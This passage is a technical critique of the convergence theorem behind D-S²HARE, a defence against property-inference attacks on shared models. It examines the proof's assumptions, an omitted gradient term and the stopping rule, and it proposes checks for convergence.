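Yang and colleagues offer a convergence theorem for D-S²HARE. In the main text they state only that the arms race converges, and they conclude from this that the two sides reach an equilibrium and that the shared model is robust against responsive attackers. The full version in their appendix is much narrower. It concerns the average size of a gradient, and it rests on assumptions that the defence, as they ran it, mostly doesn't meet.

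### What Theorem 3 states

Let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the attacker's best response to the target model $\theta$, meaning the attack model with the lowest weighted loss $L_A$ on the shadow models. The provider's objective, once the attacker has responded, is

$$D(\theta) = L_T(\theta) - \gamma L_P\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big).$$

In each of $T$ rounds, the attacker takes one noisy gradient step to lower $L_A$, and the provider takes one to lower $D$. Both step sizes are proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. Theorem 3 then gives

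$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla D(\theta_t)\|^2 = O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\Big), \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\phi_T-\phi^*(\theta_T)\|^2 = O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\Big),$$

where $O(1/\sqrt T)$ means at most some constant times $1/\sqrt T$. If the constant is 1, the average squared gradient is at most 0.01 after 10,000 rounds, and reaching 0.001 takes a million.

Like the bound of Lin and colleagues, the first result guarantees little about the final model. The squared gradient could average 0.01 over 10,000 rounds and still be 100 in the last round. The second result does concern the last round, but the proof by Yang and colleagues ends with the first result and doesn't derive the second.

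They make four assumptions:

1. Both players' gradients, the best response $\phi^*(\theta)$ and its rate of change are Lipschitz continuous, so they change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the parameters.
2. The attacker's loss is strongly convex in $\phi$, so there is exactly one best response.
3. The noise in the gradients has bounded variance.
4. The provider's estimate of $\nabla D$ has bounded size, and its systematic error, or bias, is at most $b$.

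### How the proof works

The proof closely follows the one for general bilevel problems in Chen, Sun and Yin's *Closing the Gap* (2021). Earlier methods let the follower (here the attacker) move ever faster than the leader, gave it more and more data per step, or corrected its steps with extra computation. Chen and colleagues showed that plain alternating steps are enough, because under the usual assumptions the follower's best response changes smoothly as the leader moves. Their method needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ to bring the average squared gradient down to $\epsilon$, as ordinary training with a single loss does. The best earlier bound for a comparably simple method was $1/\epsilon^{2.5}$.

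The proof tracks a quantity that combines the provider's objective with how far the attacker lags behind its best response:

$$W_t = D(\theta_t) + c\,\|\phi_t-\phi^*(\theta_t)\|^2.$$

The attacker's step reduces the lag by a fixed proportion because of strong convexity. The provider's step lowers $D$ by about $\tfrac12\eta_\theta\|\nabla D\|^2$, where $\eta_\theta$ is its step size. The decrease is smaller if the attacker is lagging, because the provider then computes its gradient for the wrong attack model. The provider's step also moves the best response, which increases the lag. If the attacker's steps are large enough compared with the provider's, the reduction in the lag outweighs both effects, and $W$ falls every round, apart from noise and bias.

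If $W$ can't fall for ever, the gradient can't stay large. Adding up the $T$ rounds and dividing by $\tfrac12\eta_\theta T$, which is proportional to $\sqrt T$, gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla D(\theta_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{C}{\sqrt T} + 2b^2.$$

The constant $C$ accounts for the starting point and the noise. Each round's noise contributes an amount proportional to $\eta_\theta^2$, and so to $1/T$, which means the total over all $T$ rounds does not depend on $T$.

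Yang and colleagues appear to have made a mistake in adapting the step sizes. In the formula of Chen and colleagues, $T$ is the number of attacker steps per round and appears in the denominator of the attacker's step size. Yang and colleagues use $T$ for the number of rounds but leave it in the denominator. As written, their formula makes each attacker step proportional to $1/T^{1.5}$ and all $T$ steps together proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, so the longer the bank trained, the less the attacker would move in total. The proof works only if that $T$ is removed from the denominator.

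Giving the attacker its own loss also greatly raises the bound on the number of attacker samples needed. In a min-max game, the bound of Chen and colleagues grows as $\kappa^3/\epsilon^2$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the attacker's largest curvature to its smallest. With separate losses it grows as $\kappa^9/\epsilon^2$, which for $\kappa = 10$ is a million times as many samples, ignoring constants. These are upper bounds, and real training may need far fewer samples.

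### The part of the gradient that the algorithm leaves out

To compute $\nabla D$, the provider has to know how the attacker's best response shifts when $\theta$ changes. At the best response, $\partial L_A/\partial\phi = 0$. This has to remain true as $\theta$ moves, and differentiating the condition with respect to $\theta$ gives the shift. Writing $V = L_T - \gamma L_P$ for the objective with $\phi$ as a separate variable, the result is

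$$\nabla D = \frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta} - \frac{\partial^2 L_A}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi}\Big(\frac{\partial^2 L_A}{\partial\phi^2}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial V}{\partial\phi},$$

with everything evaluated at $\phi = \phi^*(\theta)$.

D-S²HARE uses only the first term, because it holds the attack model fixed while it adjusts the target. This is incorrect because the attacker has its own loss. Only the first term would be needed in a true min-max game, where the second term vanishes, as the supplementary material for *Closing the Gap* shows.

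In a small example, the arms race settles at a point that is not the best one for the bank. Let $\gamma = 1$, and let the task loss be $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. The attack error on the bank's model is $1-\tfrac12\phi^2$ for $\phi$ between −1 and 1, and the attacker's loss on the shadow models is $\tfrac12(\phi-\theta)^2$, so its best response is $\phi = \theta$. If the bank treats $\phi$ as fixed, it minimizes only the task loss and chooses $\theta = 1$. The attacker responds with $\phi = 1$, and neither player moves again. The bank's objective, task loss minus attack error, is then $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$. At $\theta = 0.5$ the attacker would respond with $\phi = 0.5$, and the objective would be $0.125 - 0.875 = -0.75$, which is lower and therefore better for the bank. The true gradient at $\theta = 1$ is 1, and it stays 1 however many more rounds are run.

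The omitted term acts as the bias $b$ in the bound. Yang and colleagues assume only that $b$ is bounded. Their last inequality still contains $2b^2$, but they drop it when they state the rate. Unless the bias shrinks, they have shown only that training reaches a neighbourhood of a stationary point, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on $b$. In the example, $b = 1$, so the bound allows an average squared gradient of 2 no matter how long the bank trains.

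Chen and colleagues make the bias shrink. They include the second term and approximate the inverse of the matrix $H = \partial^2 L_A/\partial\phi^2$ by random sampling from a series:

$$H^{-1} \approx \frac1\ell\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\Big(I-\frac{H}{\ell}\Big)^n,$$

where $\ell$ is the largest curvature. Each further term multiplies the limit on the bias by $1-1/\kappa$. With $\kappa = 10$, 22 terms cut it to a tenth and 44 to a hundredth, so $N$ needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

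A bank could add this correction to D-S²HARE without writing out $H$, because the series needs only products of $H$ with a vector. For the black-box attack model, $H$ would have more than a billion entries. *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (2022) describes another option, which is to differentiate directly through the steps that trained the attack model.

### Does the defence meet the other assumptions?

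The attack model is a neural network with three hidden layers, and its loss isn't strongly convex. A strongly convex loss has one lowest point, but swapping two hidden neurons can give a different parameter list with the same loss. In the earlier two-neuron network, the lists (1, 3, 2, 5) and (2, 5, 1, 3) both multiply the input by 13, while their midpoint, (1.5, 4, 1.5, 4), multiplies it by 12. If 13 fits the data best, both lists have the lowest loss and the midpoint has a higher one. When attack models tie for the lowest loss, there is no single best response $\phi^*(\theta)$, and the distance to it in Theorem 3 is undefined.

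Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights would satisfy the assumption. The penalty is essential because 500 shadow models can't determine the weights on 1,000 query answers, so without it the loss would be flat in at least 500 directions. Little theory covers more flexible attackers. *Closing the Accuracy Gap in Stochastic First-Order Bilevel Optimization* (2026) still assumes that the follower's loss is strongly convex.

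The smoothness assumption fails in the white-box setting because a tiny change in $\theta$ can alter the order of the sorted neurons. When it does, the shadow models' weights jump, and the best response can jump too.

The proof by Yang and colleagues also assumes, without saying so, that $W$ has a lower limit. Without one, $W$ can fall for ever while the gradient stays large. Ordinary training losses can't go below zero, but the bank subtracts the attack loss, and cross-entropy has no upper limit. Suppose a parameter $\theta$ has no effect on the telemarketing predictions, and the attack model gives the true default rate a probability of $1/(1+e^\theta)$. Suppose also that the attacker's best response doesn't depend on $\theta$. The attack loss is then $\log(1+e^\theta)$, whose slope is 0.5 at $\theta = 0$ and approaches 1 as the bank keeps raising $\theta$, so the gradient grows instead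 of shrinking. All four stated assumptions can hold in this example, yet the theorem's conclusion is false. Aiming for an undecided attacker or a fixed decoy would fix this, because neither objective can go below zero.

Finally, in the proof each player takes one small step per round, but in the algorithm each player solves its whole problem before the other moves. The paper's running-time estimate allows for many training steps by both players in every round. Solving each problem fully can diverge even when small steps converge. In the toy game with $a = c = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, simultaneous steps converge for any step size below 0.8. But the provider's full reply to $\phi$ is $\theta = -2\phi$, and the attacker's full reply to $\theta$ is $\phi = 2\theta$, so each round multiplies $\theta$ by −4. Starting from 1, $\theta$ becomes −4, 16 and then −64. Chen and colleagues allow several attacker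 steps per round but only one by the provider.

A bank could build a version that comes much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. It would share the model by query only, use smooth activation functions and keep the parameters within a fixed range. The simulated attacker would be a penalised logistic regression. In training, the bank would aim to leave this attacker undecided, take one small step per round and include the missing part of the gradient. Because the simulated attacker would be cruder than the neural network, this version would probably protect less well against a real one.

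### A stationary point can still leak the secret

Even if every assumption held, $\nabla D = 0$ would mean only that no small change to the model improves the provider's objective to first order. If the objective is convex in $\theta$ and concave in $\phi$, a stationary point is also an equilibrium, as *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) proves for min-max games. With neural networks, a stationary point may be a poor local solution or even a local maximum of $D$. *Finding Second-Order Stationary Points in Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2021) therefore adds the curvature test for a strict local minimax point. Jin and colleagues also give a game that has no local minimax point, so an arms race may not have one either.

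An equilibrium also doesn't imply secrecy. Suppose the task loss is $4.5(\theta-m)^2$, where $m = 1$ if the default rate is 10% and $m = 3$ if it is 20%. The attacker is undecided at $\theta = 2$, so the bank adds a leakage term of $\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2$. The gradient is zero when $9(\theta-m) + (\theta-2) = 0$, which gives $\theta = 1.1$ at the lower default rate and $\theta = 2.9$ at the higher. Each value minimizes the combined loss for its default rate, but anyone who sees $\theta$ can tell which rate applies. Moving $\theta$ closer to 2 would increase the task loss by more than it reduced the leakage term.

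A very successful attack can make the gradient small, as happened in property unlearning. If the attack model gives the true answer a probability of 99.9%, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to its score is only 0.001. An ordinarily trained telemarketing model also has a task gradient near zero, so it can look almost stationary before the defence has changed it.

### What the stopping rule misses

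D-S²HARE stops when $\theta$ moves by less than a threshold between rounds. In the example where the algorithm settled at $\theta = 1$, the movement was zero, although the bank could still have improved its objective. If the provider takes small steps, as in the proof, whether training stops also depends on the step size. With a gradient of length 0.5 and a step size of 0.001, $\theta$ moves by 0.0005 per round, so a threshold of 0.001 would stop training at once. A smaller step size would make the model look even closer to convergence.

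The rule ignores the attacker too. Each round ends with the attacker refitting its model to the new target, but the loop never checks whether the refitted attack works better. Yang and colleagues report no gradient sizes or loss curves, so it is impossible to say how close their runs came to a stationary point. A provider could find out for its own model with a few checks:

1. Run the latest attack model on the final target. The bank already has this model, since the last round produced it. If the attack loss falls from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to 0.40, the attacker was still gaining when training stopped.
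2. Freeze the target and train new attack models from scratch, with several random starts and several architectures. Weight the shadow models for the final target and compare losses on shadow models kept out of training. If a new attack model does clearly better than the simulated attacker, the simulated attacker had not reached its best response. Comparing losses avoids the problem that two attack models can have different parameters and still do the same thing. This is a test of convergence, and the bank still needs defended shadow models to test secrecy.
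3. Measure the gradient with the attacker's response included. Move $\theta$ a little in one direction and then in the opposite one, refit the attack model each time from the same starting weights, and compare the provider's objective. In the example, moving from $\theta = 1$ to 1.1 and 0.9 gives −0.39 and −0.59. The difference of 0.20 over a distance of 0.2 recovers the true gradient of 1. With the attack model held fixed, both values would be −0.495, and the bank would see no slope. A large model has too many directions to try them all, so the bank should include those that most increase the new attackers' error.
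4. Repeat the training with four times as many rounds and half the step size. According to the theorem, the limit on the average squared gradient should halve. If the measured average levels off instead, the missing part of the gradient is a likely cause.
5. Keep training after the stopping rule has been met, and record the task loss and the attack loss separately. If the attack loss swings up and down, the players are still chasing each other.
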